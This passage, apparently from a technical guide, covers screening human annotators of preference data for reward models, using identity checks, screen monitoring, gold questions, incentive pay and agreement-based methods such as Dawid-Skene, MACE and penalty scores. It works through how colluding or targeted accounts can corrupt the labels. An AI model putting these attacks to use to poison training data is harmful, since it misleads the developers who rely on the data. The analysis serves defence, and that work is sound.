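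In a paid workforce, each account's daily limit should be based on how long the work takes. If a careful annotator needs five minutes for each comparison, they can do 96 in an eight-hour day. An account that submits 250 in a day probably belongs to someone who is skimming or has automated the job, or to several people taking turns.

### Real people who submit a model's choices

None of these checks shows whether the annotator made the judgment personally. An annotator can pass a face match and then paste pairs of responses into a chatbot. Cox's reporting on contractors who lost their jobs for using AI shows that this happens on projects for a leading developer, but it describes individual cases and gives no rate.

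AI-run accounts are especially hard to detect when annotators only compare responses, because AI-text detectors need text and a click on the preferred response contains none. Adler and colleagues describe a similar problem on social media, where AI-run accounts could push an agenda without writing anything, by choosing which posts by real people to share.

Some collectors ask annotators to explain their choices, and these explanations can be checked with detectors of AI-generated content. Adler and colleagues warn that such detectors make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them, and that people can alter text to avoid detection. Detectors may also flag an honest annotator who uses AI only to correct their English. The ban on detectors in the OpenAI projects therefore seems sensible.

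Platforms can instead watch people work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice under which Outlier may capture a contributor's screen about once a minute on some projects, and sometimes record video. The images can include other tabs and private messages. Automated detections can lead to suspension or loss of pay, in severe cases after a single image.

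If a chatbot is on the screen for ten seconds each time an annotator uses it, taking one screen capture a minute gives about a one in six chance of catching each use. After 20 uses, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − (5/6)^20, or about 97%. The captures will therefore almost certainly catch a regular user, but they will never catch someone who uses the chatbot on a phone next to the computer. They probably work well against people who do not know about them or have not thought much about them. However, they cannot show why a chatbot was open, so an annotator who was only looking up a word could lose their pay.

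### What the checks cost honest people

Every identity check turns away some honest people. Some have no passport, bank card or phone of their own, and others do not want to show theirs to a company they have barely heard of. Both groups should be counted in the false rejection rate, but they are easy to miss because people who leave at the registration page never produce a label.

A collector can at least count how many people give up at each step of the check. It could also let a small random group of newcomers skip the check, keep their labels out of the training data, and see whether they choose differently from the people who passed. If they do, the check is changing the result as well as the number of annotators.

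Losing anonymity may also change what people are willing to ask and say. Adler and colleagues point out that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments express opinions without fear of retribution. On a voting site where visitors write their own prompts, a passport check would probably discourage questions about politics, illness or problems at work. Those who stayed might ask about safer subjects, leaving the dataset with fewer comparisons on the topics where people's preferences differ most.

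Some people lose access because of where they live. AlgorithmWatch reports that Remotasks, an annotation platform that also belongs to Scale AI, closed all its business in Kenya in March 2024. It does not give a reason, so the closure can't be taken as evidence of a measure against fraud. The reporters think the closure may explain why so many of the people who offered to work on rented accounts were Kenyan, since many people there had already done this kind of work.

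If so, closing a platform in a country may not remove its people from the data. Their labels may just be recorded under Canadian or Italian names. For a collector that wants to know how preferences vary between countries, this false information is worse than a gap.

Identity checks can also bring legal trouble. On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) alleges that Scale AI collects huge amounts of personal data and forces workers through "an invasive biometric verification" before they can earn money.

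Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that the complaints accuse Scale AI of using advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, making workers repeat biometric checks run by a firm called Persona, and leaving requests for personal data unanswered. By early November no regulator had ruled on the complaints.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters, quoted in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said that it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses these tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately.

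Consent may be a weak defence when people must agree to get paid. According to Popular AI, Scale AI's notice cites "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the legal ground for screen monitoring. That ground requires weighing the company's needs against the workers' rights. Contributors who refuse the monitoring can remain on Outlier but cannot do paid work on projects that require it.

The outcome matters to anyone who screens annotators, because the repeated face checks in the complaints are also the most direct defence against sold accounts. But a collector could drop the advertising trackers without making fraud any easier, and it could keep less of the data from the face checks. Outlier's privacy policy, as Popular AI describes it, allows the company to keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. A collector needs some record of the identity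 document to block a second account in the same name, but it doesn't need to keep selfies for that long.

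## Screening annotators with questions whose answers are known

An annotator who passes an identity check may still click at random. To detect this, collectors mix in gold questions, which are comparisons whose right answer they already know, and check each person's score on them. The method was already in use in 2018, when *SemStyle*, a paper on image captions, described how the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower put gold questions into every task and required workers to get at least 70% of them right.

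The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of responses on which careful people nearly always agree, and record the right answer.
2. Mix these pairs into the ordinary work at random, and shuffle which response is on the left.
3. Decide how many gold questions each annotator will answer and how many they have to get right.
4. If an annotator fails, stop sending them work, discard their labels and give those comparisons to somebody else.
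5. Replace gold questions that too many annotators have seen, or that good annotators keep getting wrong.

*DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing responses when annotators disagree, follows most of these steps. About 10% of its items are checks. Some are attention checks, which tell the annotator which response to pick or pair a sensible response with a nonsensical one. The rest are gold items, which test whether the annotator follows the scoring rules. The researchers exclude people who fail more than about two attention checks or miss more than about 20% of the gold items, and reassign the affected work.

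A fixed limit on the number of failed attention checks becomes stricter the longer someone works. An annotator who fails 5% of checks has about an 8% chance of failing more than two of the first 20, and a 58% chance of failing more than two of the first 60. A limit on the share of checks failed does not have this problem.

Filtering can remove a substantial share of the labels collected. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, began with 972 judgments and dropped 151 of them (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

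### Why preferences make this hard

Gold questions need an answer key, but most pairs of chatbot responses have no clear right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses to "What is the history of the bed?" Both are reasonable, and it is unclear which is better. If a collector used the boiler emails as a gold question, with the polite one as the right answer, 27 in 100 honest annotators would get it wrong.

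On CrowdFlower's advice, *SemStyle* made gold questions out of those on which all three annotators had given the same answer. For preferences, three annotators are too few. Three honest annotators would agree on the boiler emails about 41% of the time (0.73³ + 0.27³ ≈ 0.41). Ten would agree only about 4% of the time, so ten annotators per question is a more sensible minimum.

Some screening questions have answers that don't depend on taste, such as when one response contains an arithmetic mistake or answers a different prompt. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) used test pairs that contained the same conditions in a different order, so an attentive person should have had no preference. A collector whose form allows ties could do the same with two responses that differ only in the order of a list.

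### Letting a reward model choose the questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues propose two criteria for gold questions in preference data. The answer should be nearly certain, because otherwise a wrong answer may only show a difference in taste. The question should also look like the ordinary ones, or annotators may pay attention only when they notice a test.

Their method uses an existing reward model to find such pairs. Its scores for the two responses give a Bradley-Terry probability p that people prefer the first. The certainty of the pair is then

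c = 2 × |p − 1/2|

The certainty is 0 when the reward model splits the probability evenly between the two responses and 1 when it gives all of it to one. The boiler emails, with p = 0.73, have a certainty of 0.46 and would rank far below the top of the list. The collector takes the most certain pairs, preferably a few tens to a hundred, and can ask experts to remove any bad ones.

To test the method, the researchers compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets. In most of the datasets, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time. In one of the six, UltraFeedback, the recorded preferences came from GPT-4, so a match there only shows that two AI models agree. Even with a 90% match, a gold set of 20 questions could include two doubtful ones, which is a good reason to pay for the expert review.

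They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants. Each person judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the participants saw gold questions that the reward model had picked, with a certainty above 0.999. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half their base pay depended on the check.

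| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven questions, if they passed | Accuracy if they failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better annotators from worse ones somewhat more clearly, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each person answered seven other questions, so a gap of 11 points is less than one question, and even the people who failed were right four times out of five. Those seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment does not show how the two groups would behave on contested pairs. One of the added instructions told people to pick the harmful response, although the task was to pick the safer one, so someone who missed the instruction but judged the responses well would have failed.

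The two criteria also conflict. If most pairs in a dataset are close calls, a pair with an obvious answer does not look ordinary. Easy gold questions will also miss workers who judge easy pairs sensibly but guess on long ones. A collector could include a few long responses in which the decisive mistake comes late, but would have to check carefully that honest workers find it.

A reward model is trained on earlier annotators' choices, so one response in a pair can look certain to be better because nearly all of those annotators shared a taste, such as a liking for long answers. New annotators with a different taste would then fail the screening.

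### Setting the pass mark

Suppose each annotator answers 20 gold questions and has to match the key on 14, which is the 70% that CrowdFlower required. If someone matches each question with probability q, their chance of passing is

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 14 to 20, of C(20, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions they get right. For a random clicker, q = 0.5 and every possible set of answers is equally likely. There are 1,048,576 of these, and 60,460 have at least 14 right, so a random clicker passes about 5.8% of the time.

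An annotator who matches the key 90% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of failing the screening. If the key contains contested items, an equally careful annotator with different tastes might match it 70% of the time, and would then have about a 39% chance of failing.

| Pass mark out of 20 | Random clicker passes | 90% annotator fails | 70% annotator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 0.01% | 11% |
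| 14 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 39% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 76% |

A low average false rejection rate can hide a high rate in one group of honest annotators. In a pool of 1,000 honest annotators, of whom 100 match the answer key 70% of the time and the rest 90%, the test with a pass mark of 14 rejects about 41 people, or 4% of the pool. About 39 of those 41 come from the group of 100.

If 100 random clickers apply, about six pass the first round. A second round of 20 new questions with the same pass mark reduces that to an average of 0.3, or about one for every 300 who apply. Only 0.5% of annotators who answer with 90% accuracy fail at least one of the two rounds, but for those with 70% accuracy, the second round raises the share who fail from 39% to 63%.

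Adding up the scores from the two rounds is usually better than requiring a pass in each. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 27, about 1.9% of random clickers pass and 30% of annotators who answer 70% correctly fail. Both rates are lower than after one round of 20. The drawback is that some clickers stay until the 40th question, so the collector should hold back their labels, and ideally their bonuses, until then.

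A collector also has to stop people from trying again. At 5.8% per attempt, a random clicker who can open new accounts has a better than even chance of passing within 12 attempts. By the earlier cost formula, the test multiplies the effective cost of an admitted random account by about 17, from 10 cents to $1.73, but it hardly raises the cost for an attacker who reads the questions.

Adjusting the pass mark can't correct errors in the answer key. If many people with otherwise high scores miss the same question, the question is probably at fault, and the *SemStyle* researchers revised or removed several questions for this reason. This check misses questions that only a tenth of annotators dispute, because the other nine-tenths match the key. The only way to find those is to show the questions to people who are likely to disagree before using them for screening.

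### How many gold questions to use

Every gold question takes the place of a comparison that the collector wanted to know about. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for tasks in which people estimate numbers, such as prices. If each worker answers ℓ questions in total and k of them are gold, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

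(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Adding gold questions lowers the numerator because they give a better measure of each worker's bias, but it also lowers the denominator because workers answer fewer real questions. The best number of gold questions, k, is close to the square root of ℓ, the total number of questions each worker answers. Someone who answers 400 questions should therefore get about 20 gold ones.

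The number of gold questions does not need to be exact. With ℓ = 400 questions in total, using 10 or 40 gold questions instead of 20 increases the error by only 2% or 3%. Using 5 increases it by 10%, and using 100 increases it by 22%. If workers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their bias, the rule becomes the square root of 3ℓ, or about 35 gold questions out of 400.

The rule predicted the best number of gold questions well for forecasts of American football scores, but its prediction was too low for household prices. It also assumes that the collector scores workers on gold questions alone. Methods that also use agreement between workers need fewer gold questions, though in one simulation with a wrong statistical model, they needed almost half of all the questions to be gold.

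The rule is only a rough guide for preference collectors, because it was made for correcting people's estimates, not for deciding whom to remove. It assigns too few gold questions to people who do little work. Someone who gives 16 labels would get four. If passing required all four correct answers, 6% of random clickers would pass, and 34% of annotators who match the key 90% of the time would fail. To keep both errors below 5%, a collector needs at least 13 gold questions per person, however few labels the person gives.

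### Expert checks and repeated questions

A collector that cannot find enough clear pairs can ask an expert to label some of each annotator's ordinary comparisons, or give the annotator some comparisons twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare the two. They assume that an annotator judges a share η of the comparisons attentively and flips a coin on the rest. For either check, the chance of a match is then

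P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. At c = 0 the check reveals nothing, because an attentive annotator matches as often as a coin does.

For expert checks, c depends on how clear the pair is. If 73% of people prefer the polite boiler email and the expert is a typical person, c is 4 × 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.21, and a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert only 61% of the time. For repeated questions, c doesn't depend on whether anyone else shares the annotator's taste. It is 1 − δ, where δ is the share of attentive judgments on which the annotator is effectively guessing the second time.

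The researchers estimated how many expert checks it takes to tell attentive annotators from less attentive ones. On three of four preference datasets, the estimate was 100 to 500 per annotator, even assuming the expert knew exactly how people would split on each pair. That many checks makes little sense for someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, and the researchers point out that a company that could afford them could hire the experts to do the labelling.

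Repeated questions look much cheaper, but this depends on how consistent careful annotators are. Liu, Wang and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main payment simulations, which means a careful annotator gives the same answer 99% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If they were attentive throughout, δ is about 0.64. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the form also allowed ties.

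The table shows how many checks a collector needs to tell careful annotators from those who answer at random, while rejecting no more than about 5% of the careful ones and accepting no more than about 5% of the random ones.

| Check | How often a careful annotator matches | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated question, if people are 99% consistent | 99% | 5 |
| Gold question with a sound key | 90% | 13 |
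| Repeated question, if people are 68% consistent | 68% | About 80 |
| Expert label on pairs like the boiler emails | 61% | About 250 |

Good gold questions are therefore worth considerable effort to find. If a collector does repeat questions, it should repeat pairs for which the annotator first reported a strong preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found low consistency among slight preferences and left them out when testing models.

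Repeated questions catch people who click at random. If the collector swaps the two responses when repeating a question, they also catch people who always choose the one on the left. They do not catch a spammer who always picks the longer response, since that person answers the same way every time. Screening with repeated questions can also remove honest people who are undecided. These people may not be a random group, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions.

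### Paying for attention

A collector can pay annotators more for scoring well instead of removing those who score badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues study two ways to do this. A bonus contract pays everyone a base wage and adds a fixed bonus for anyone who reaches the pass mark. A linear contract pays in proportion to the score. In both cases, the collector cannot see how attentive the annotator is, and the annotator chooses how much effort to make knowing this.

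Suppose the test has 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 14, and an annotator matches the key 90% of the time when attentive and 50% when guessing. The table compares a $10 bonus with a linear contract that pays 50 cents per match, excluding the base wage.

| Share of questions judged attentively | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Expected linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8% | $9.98 | $9.00 |
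| 80% | 95% | $9.46 | $8.20 |
| 60% | 75% | $7.53 | $7.40 |
| 0% | 5.8% | $0.58 | $5.00 |

The bonus strongly discourages random clicking but does little to stop a good annotator from paying less attention. Someone who stops paying attention to a fifth of the questions loses only $0.52 on average, compared with $0.80 under the linear contract. Raising the pass mark to 16 would increase the loss to $2.42. However, 4% of fully attentive annotators would then miss the bonus through bad luck, as would 76% of those whose different tastes lead them to match the key only 70% of the time.

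Using more gold questions does not entirely solve this, because as the score becomes more reliable, annotators can safely work closer to the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the shortfall between the company's result and what it could achieve if it saw everyone's effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus contract and 1/n under a linear one, and no contract shrinks it faster than 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. These results assume that annotators dislike risky pay. If they care only about their average pay, a suitable linear contract eliminates the shortfall with any number of checks.

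*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes an older scheme that lets workers skip questions when they don't know the answer. Each skipped gold question lowers the final payment, and each correct answer to one multiplies it. For preference data, this might reduce guessing on close pairs, but a collector who wants to know how people split on those pairs would lose some of that information.

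The Prolific experiment offered everyone the same bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The best evidence on that question comes from a different task. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs. They measured accuracy by how well the boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between a bonus for high scores on gold questions (74.7) and a warning that low scores would mean losing future work (75.5).

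In another version of the task, workers got only 4 cents per photograph up front and the rest afterwards, as a bonus for each face they boxed correctly. Accuracy fell from 73.7 under ordinary pay to 59.5. The researchers suspect that people were unwilling to put effort into work with so little guaranteed pay. A collector that adds a bonus should therefore probably still pay a normal base wage.

### Visible gold

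Collectors normally keep gold questions secret. With visible gold, the annotator sees the right answer and their own score immediately after responding. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared visible gold with several other ways to improve the work, including higher pay for harder photographs and splitting photographs into smaller tasks. Only visible gold improved on ordinary pay, raising accuracy from 73.7 to 75.5.

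An improved version reached 79.3. It tested workers often at first, on questions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then on only one in 20 after the 50th. Over 100 questions, this took about 11 gold questions, compared with 20 when every fifth question was gold. A banner showed workers their current accuracy. Workers who failed a gold question got another one immediately, and the system blocked those who failed three in a row and had a low overall average.

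Annotators can point out mistakes in the answer key only if they learn which questions were gold. For preference data, this may be the main advantage of visible gold. If several annotators explain why they disagree with an answer, the collector can remove the question before rejecting anyone else because of it.

But we shouldn't expect the same improvement on preferences. Showing people the correct position of a box around a face makes them better at the task, whereas showing them the "right" answer to a matter of taste teaches them to imitate the collector. That may be what a developer wants if annotators are meant to extend its own judgment, but it spoils the data if they are supposed to report what they like. In that case, the questions whose answers are shown to annotators should test only for factual mistakes and broken instructions.

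### Attackers, chatbots and shared answers

Gold questions do not stop a targeted attacker, who can answer all of them honestly. In the earlier example about one company's products, if the attacker matches the answer key 90% of the time, both accounts pass the 20-question test more than 99% of the time, and all 93 false labels enter the data. The collector could add gold questions about products but would have to guess the right topic, and the attacker could still answer honestly whenever one response was obviously better. Gold answers can also help test clusters of accounts that behave alike, but only if those accounts answer the collector's chosen questions dishonestly.

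Chatbots are an equally serious problem, because gold questions test attention, not whether the annotator is human. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on three small open models fill in a web survey, and all three passed the attention checks in every run. Questions chosen because they are easy for a reward model are presumably easy for other AI models too.

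The threat from AI-written answers depends on the workforce. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of survey answers written with AI help ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures come from surveys and may not carry over to preference comparisons. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, lists attention checks among their common safeguards against AI-generated answers, but describes current safeguards as often subjective, impossible to verify or easy to get around.

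Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that cooperating annotators can exploit the limited size of a gold set to work out which questions are probably gold, even when the collector randomises the gold questions or generates them automatically.

One remedy is for the collector to use a larger set of gold questions and keep replacing them. If 1,000 annotators each answer the same 20 questions, all 1,000 see every question. If the collector draws each person's 20 from a set of 2,000, about ten people see each question. However, someone has to check the 2,000 questions. With ten judges per question and five minutes per judgment, this takes about 1,670 hours, as long as all 1,000 annotators together spend answering their gold questions. A reward model can reduce this work by finding promising pairs, but people still have to review them.

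Replacing questions also limits how long a good annotator can work. CrowdFlower never gave the same gold question to the same worker twice, so a worker who had seen them all could not continue. Visible gold makes this worse, because workers learn that a question is gold once they have answered it, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that they can then easily flag it to others. But visible gold can still train honest annotators after it has stopped catching dishonest ones.

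Public voting sites can hardly use gold questions. Visitors write their own prompts, so a prepared comparison would stand out, and someone who casts three or four votes would leave before finishing even the shortest useful test.

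## Scoring annotators by their agreement with others

A collector without an answer key can still check how often annotators agree when several of them judge the same comparisons. Those who usually agree with the rest are probably paying attention, and those who agree no more often than chance are probably not. The difficulty is that the collector has to infer the right answers from the same annotators being judged, without yet knowing whom to trust.

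### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with this problem in medical records, where observers make mistakes and nobody has the patient's true answer. Their method starts with estimates of the true answers, uses them to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. They call this procedure, known as expectation-maximisation (EM), "slow but sure".

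Suppose five annotators judge the same six pairs of responses.

| Comparison | Maya | Noor | Omar | Pia | Raj | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | B |

The simplest version gives each annotator a single accuracy and assumes that A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand. The first round uses the majority's answers as the guess. Maya and Noor match it five times out of six, so each has 5 to 1 odds of being right. Omar, Pia and Raj match it four times out of six, so each has odds of 2 to 1.

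The collector then judges each comparison again by multiplying the odds of the people on each side. On comparison 6, A has 5 × 5 = 25 and B has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The probability that A is right is therefore 25/33, or 76%, although B won the vote three to two. The other five answers stay the same, with probabilities of 98% for the first four and 93% for the fifth.

The second round uses these probabilities instead of the majority's answers. Omar's six answers have probabilities of 0.98, 0.02, 0.98, 0.02, 0.93 and 0.24 of being right, which average 0.53.

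| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Maya and Noor | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of Omar | 67% | 53% |
| Accuracy of Pia and Raj | 67% | 55% |
| Probability that A is right on comparison 6 | 76% | 99% |

After two rounds, the method rates Omar, Pia and Raj as barely more accurate than chance, so Maya's and Noor's labels decide nearly everything. If those two are careful and the others are not, this is a clear improvement on majority voting. But Maya and Noor gave identical answers, so Noor could just as well be Maya's second account. If Noor's labels are removed and the resulting tie on comparison 5 counts as half right for everyone, the same calculation favors B in comparison 6 with a probability of 81% after the first round. The method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so annotators can gain weight by copying others' labels.

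The full method, described in Toloka's software documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer. For preferences, a collector could record whether the annotator chose the longer or the shorter response, since "left" and "right" are not very useful categories. Someone who always picks the longer response would then have an error rate of 0% when the longer one is better and 100% when the shorter one is, so the method would give their votes no weight.

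### What agreement means for preferences

These methods assume that every comparison has a true answer. For subjective questions, *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) defines the true answer as the majority opinion of the population. An annotator's "accuracy" is then how often they agree with the majority, and the 27 in 100 honest people who disagree with it on the boiler emails are counted as making an error.

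When an annotator's accuracy is below 50%, their votes count in reverse. If someone sides with the majority only 30% of the time, the odds that they are right are 3 to 7, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. This makes sense for a saboteur who reliably picks the worse response, but it also reverses the sincere votes of an honest annotator who often disagrees with the majority.

Annotators with the same tastes still disagree sometimes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators repeated only 68% of their own choices, so two people with identical tastes would also agree only about 68% of the time. A collector who rejected everyone below 70% agreement on a task like this would probably lose many good annotators.

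### MACE

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) describes a related model. On each item, an annotator either copies the true answer, with probability θ, or spams, which means ignoring the item and choosing according to a fixed personal habit. The same annotator can do both, so θ measures how often they are trustworthy rather than sorting people into good and bad.

If an annotator who is spamming clicks left with probability h, then

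P(clicks left, if left is right) = θ + (1 − θ) × h

P(clicks left, if right is right) = (1 − θ) × h

An annotator with θ = 0.6 and h = 0.9 clicks left 96% of the time when left is correct and 36% of the time when it is wrong, so a left click favours left by only 2.7 to 1. The same annotator clicks right 64% of the time when right is correct and 4% of the time when it is wrong, so a right click favours right by 16 to 1. MACE can therefore use a lazy annotator's occasional good labels, which the collector would lose by removing the annotator.

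MACE learns θ and the habits by the same kind of alternation as Dawid-Skene. It starts from random values, runs 50 rounds, and repeats this 100 times to avoid getting stuck with a poor solution. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three Mechanical Turk datasets for which experts had supplied the right answers. In all three, θ had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' real accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for how often each annotator agreed with the others.

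Those results come from a version that assumes nearly every annotator either tries or doesn't care. Without this assumption, the correlation fell to 0.44 on one dataset, where almost all the annotators were nearly always right. The final labels also improved only modestly. Compared with majority voting, accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on one dataset and from 93% to 94% on another, and stayed at 99% on the third. MACE looks more useful for deciding whom to invite back than for correcting labels.

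MACE is a poor fit for matters of taste because it assumes that anyone who tries gets the right answer. Suppose all the pairs are like the boiler emails, the collector shuffles the sides, and an attentive annotator sides with the majority 73% of the time. MACE treats the other 27% as wrong guesses made while spamming. Half of all guesses would match the majority by chance, so it estimates that this annotator spams 54% of the time. People with minority tastes get even lower scores, which makes θ a risky basis for removing annotators from subjective data.

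### When errors are chosen

Dawid-Skene and MACE cope well with random clickers and with people who always click the same side, at least while there are enough good annotators. In both models, an annotator's error rates stay the same across comparisons and do not depend on what other annotators do. An attacker can violate both assumptions by choosing which comparisons to get wrong and coordinating those errors with others.

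Suppose 1,000 honest people each label ten comparisons from a set of 2,000, so that each comparison gets five honest labels. Six colluding accounts then label all 2,000 wrongly. They make up only 0.6% of the accounts, but they win every vote by six to five, even if the honest annotators never make a mistake. If Dawid-Skene starts from the majority's answers, it estimates the six accounts' accuracy at 100% and everyone else's at 0%, and further rounds don't change these estimates. Jagabathula and colleagues prove more generally that when the colluders outnumber the honest labels on each item, both majority voting and EM get every answer wrong.

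The six accounts can do this only because they see every comparison. Under random assignment with the same limit of ten labels per account, they would give 60 labels in total and could hardly change anything.

A targeted attacker can instead build a good record on ordinary comparisons and give false labels on one topic. Suppose honest annotators agree with the majority 80% of the time. An attacker does the same on 450 ordinary comparisons, then gives false labels on 50 about one company's products. Their overall accuracy is 360/500, or 72%. Dawid-Skene weights annotators by the logarithm of their odds of being correct, which is 1.39 for an honest annotator and 0.94 for the attacker. The attacker's false labels therefore count about two-thirds as much as an honest annotator's labels. Separate scores for each topic would help, but few annotators label enough comparisons on any one topic to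 estimate them reliably.

### Penalties for disagreement

In *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014) and a longer 2017 paper, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman look for annotators whose pattern of disagreement is unusual, without modelling how bad annotators behave. They remove these annotators before applying majority voting, EM or another method to the remaining labels. They propose two ways of scoring annotators, the soft penalty and the hard penalty.

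Both ignore unanimous comparisons. Under the soft penalty, the people on each side of a contested comparison split one unit of penalty equally. On comparison 1 in the earlier table, the four people who chose A get a quarter of a unit each, and Raj, the only one who chose B, gets a whole unit. An annotator's score is their average penalty over the contested comparisons they labelled. Maya and Noor score 0.31, Pia and Raj 0.43, and Omar 0.53, so Omar would be removed first.

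If there are no attackers and honest annotators are right more than half the time on average, more accurate annotators get lower expected penalties. Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that the share of reliable annotators wrongly flagged shrinks towards zero as the workforce grows, even if the number of labels per annotator grows only with the logarithm of the workforce's size.

The results with attackers depend on an honest majority. Let q be the share of annotators who are honest and μ the average probability that an honest annotator gives the right answer. If the rest always give the same label, honest annotators can have the lower expected penalty only if

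q × μ > 1/2

More than 56% of annotators have to be honest when μ = 0.9, and more than 68% when μ = 0.73, as on pairs like the boiler emails.

Even that may not be enough, because a second condition depends on how often the fixed label happens to be right. The table applies their formulas to a platform with five labels per comparison and shuffled sides, where 20% of annotators always click left.

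| Kind of pair | Honest annotators side with the majority | Average penalty, honest | Average penalty, always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Like the boiler emails | 73% | 0.36 | 0.35 |

On the contested pairs, annotators who never read the responses get slightly better scores than honest annotators, because they always agree with each other while honest annotators often split. About 83% of annotators would have to be honest before the soft penalty ranked the honest ones higher. A collector can spot annotators who always click left from the raw clicks, but a shared habit such as choosing the longer response is harder to see. Computing penalties only on fairly clear pairs, which a reward model can help to find, therefore seems sensible.

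### The hard penalty

The soft penalty also fails against the six colluders. Each comparison has five honest labels and six false ones, so honest people score 1/5 and the colluders score 1/6.

For each side of a contested comparison, the hard penalty assigns the whole unit to one person on that side. It chooses these people to spread the penalties as evenly as possible over the workforce, then adds up each person's penalties instead of averaging them. In the example, the 2,000 units on the honest side can be spread over 1,000 people, at two each. Only six accounts are on the false side, so they get about 333 of its 2,000 units each.

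The algorithm can also choose the answer to each comparison, by taking the side whose representative has the lower penalty. If honest annotators never make mistakes, the proof shows that the six accounts can corrupt at most 24 of the 2,000 comparisons, whatever labels they give. They could corrupt all 2,000 under majority voting.

This limit rises with every honest annotator who makes mistakes. Almost everyone sometimes disagrees with the majority about preferences. If they all count as mistaken, the limit covers every comparison, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

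No method that relies on the labels alone can prevent all damage. If an attacker always gives the opposite answer to the only honest annotator, no one can tell from the labels which of them is honest. Larger groups of attackers can create the same ambiguity by reversing the answer patterns of some honest annotators. With five honest labels per comparison, 60 colluders can always create at least six comparisons on which no such method does better than guessing. Collecting more honest labels per comparison reduces the number of comparisons they can corrupt this way.

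The hard penalty works well alongside a limit on labels per account. If each account may give only ten labels, the attacker needs 1,200 accounts to put six false labels on all 2,000 comparisons. The fake accounts would then average fewer than two penalties each and look better than the honest annotators, but the attacker would need more accounts than the platform has honest annotators.

The hard penalty's main drawback is the risk to honest people who do a lot of work. Someone who labels all 2,000 comparisons and is the only dissenter on 10% of them gets at least 200 units of penalty, while a random clicker with ten labels gets at most ten. In a paid workforce where a few people do most of the labelling, the penalty could easily remove an experienced annotator with unusual tastes and keep the spammers.

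### Gains on real datasets

Jagabathula and colleagues tested the penalties on five crowdsourced datasets with known answers. They removed the person with the highest penalty, recalculated everyone else's, and repeated the process, removing up to ten people in total. The table shows the results for majority voting.

| Dataset | Workers | Majority vote alone | After soft penalty | After hard penalty | Workers removed by hard penalty |
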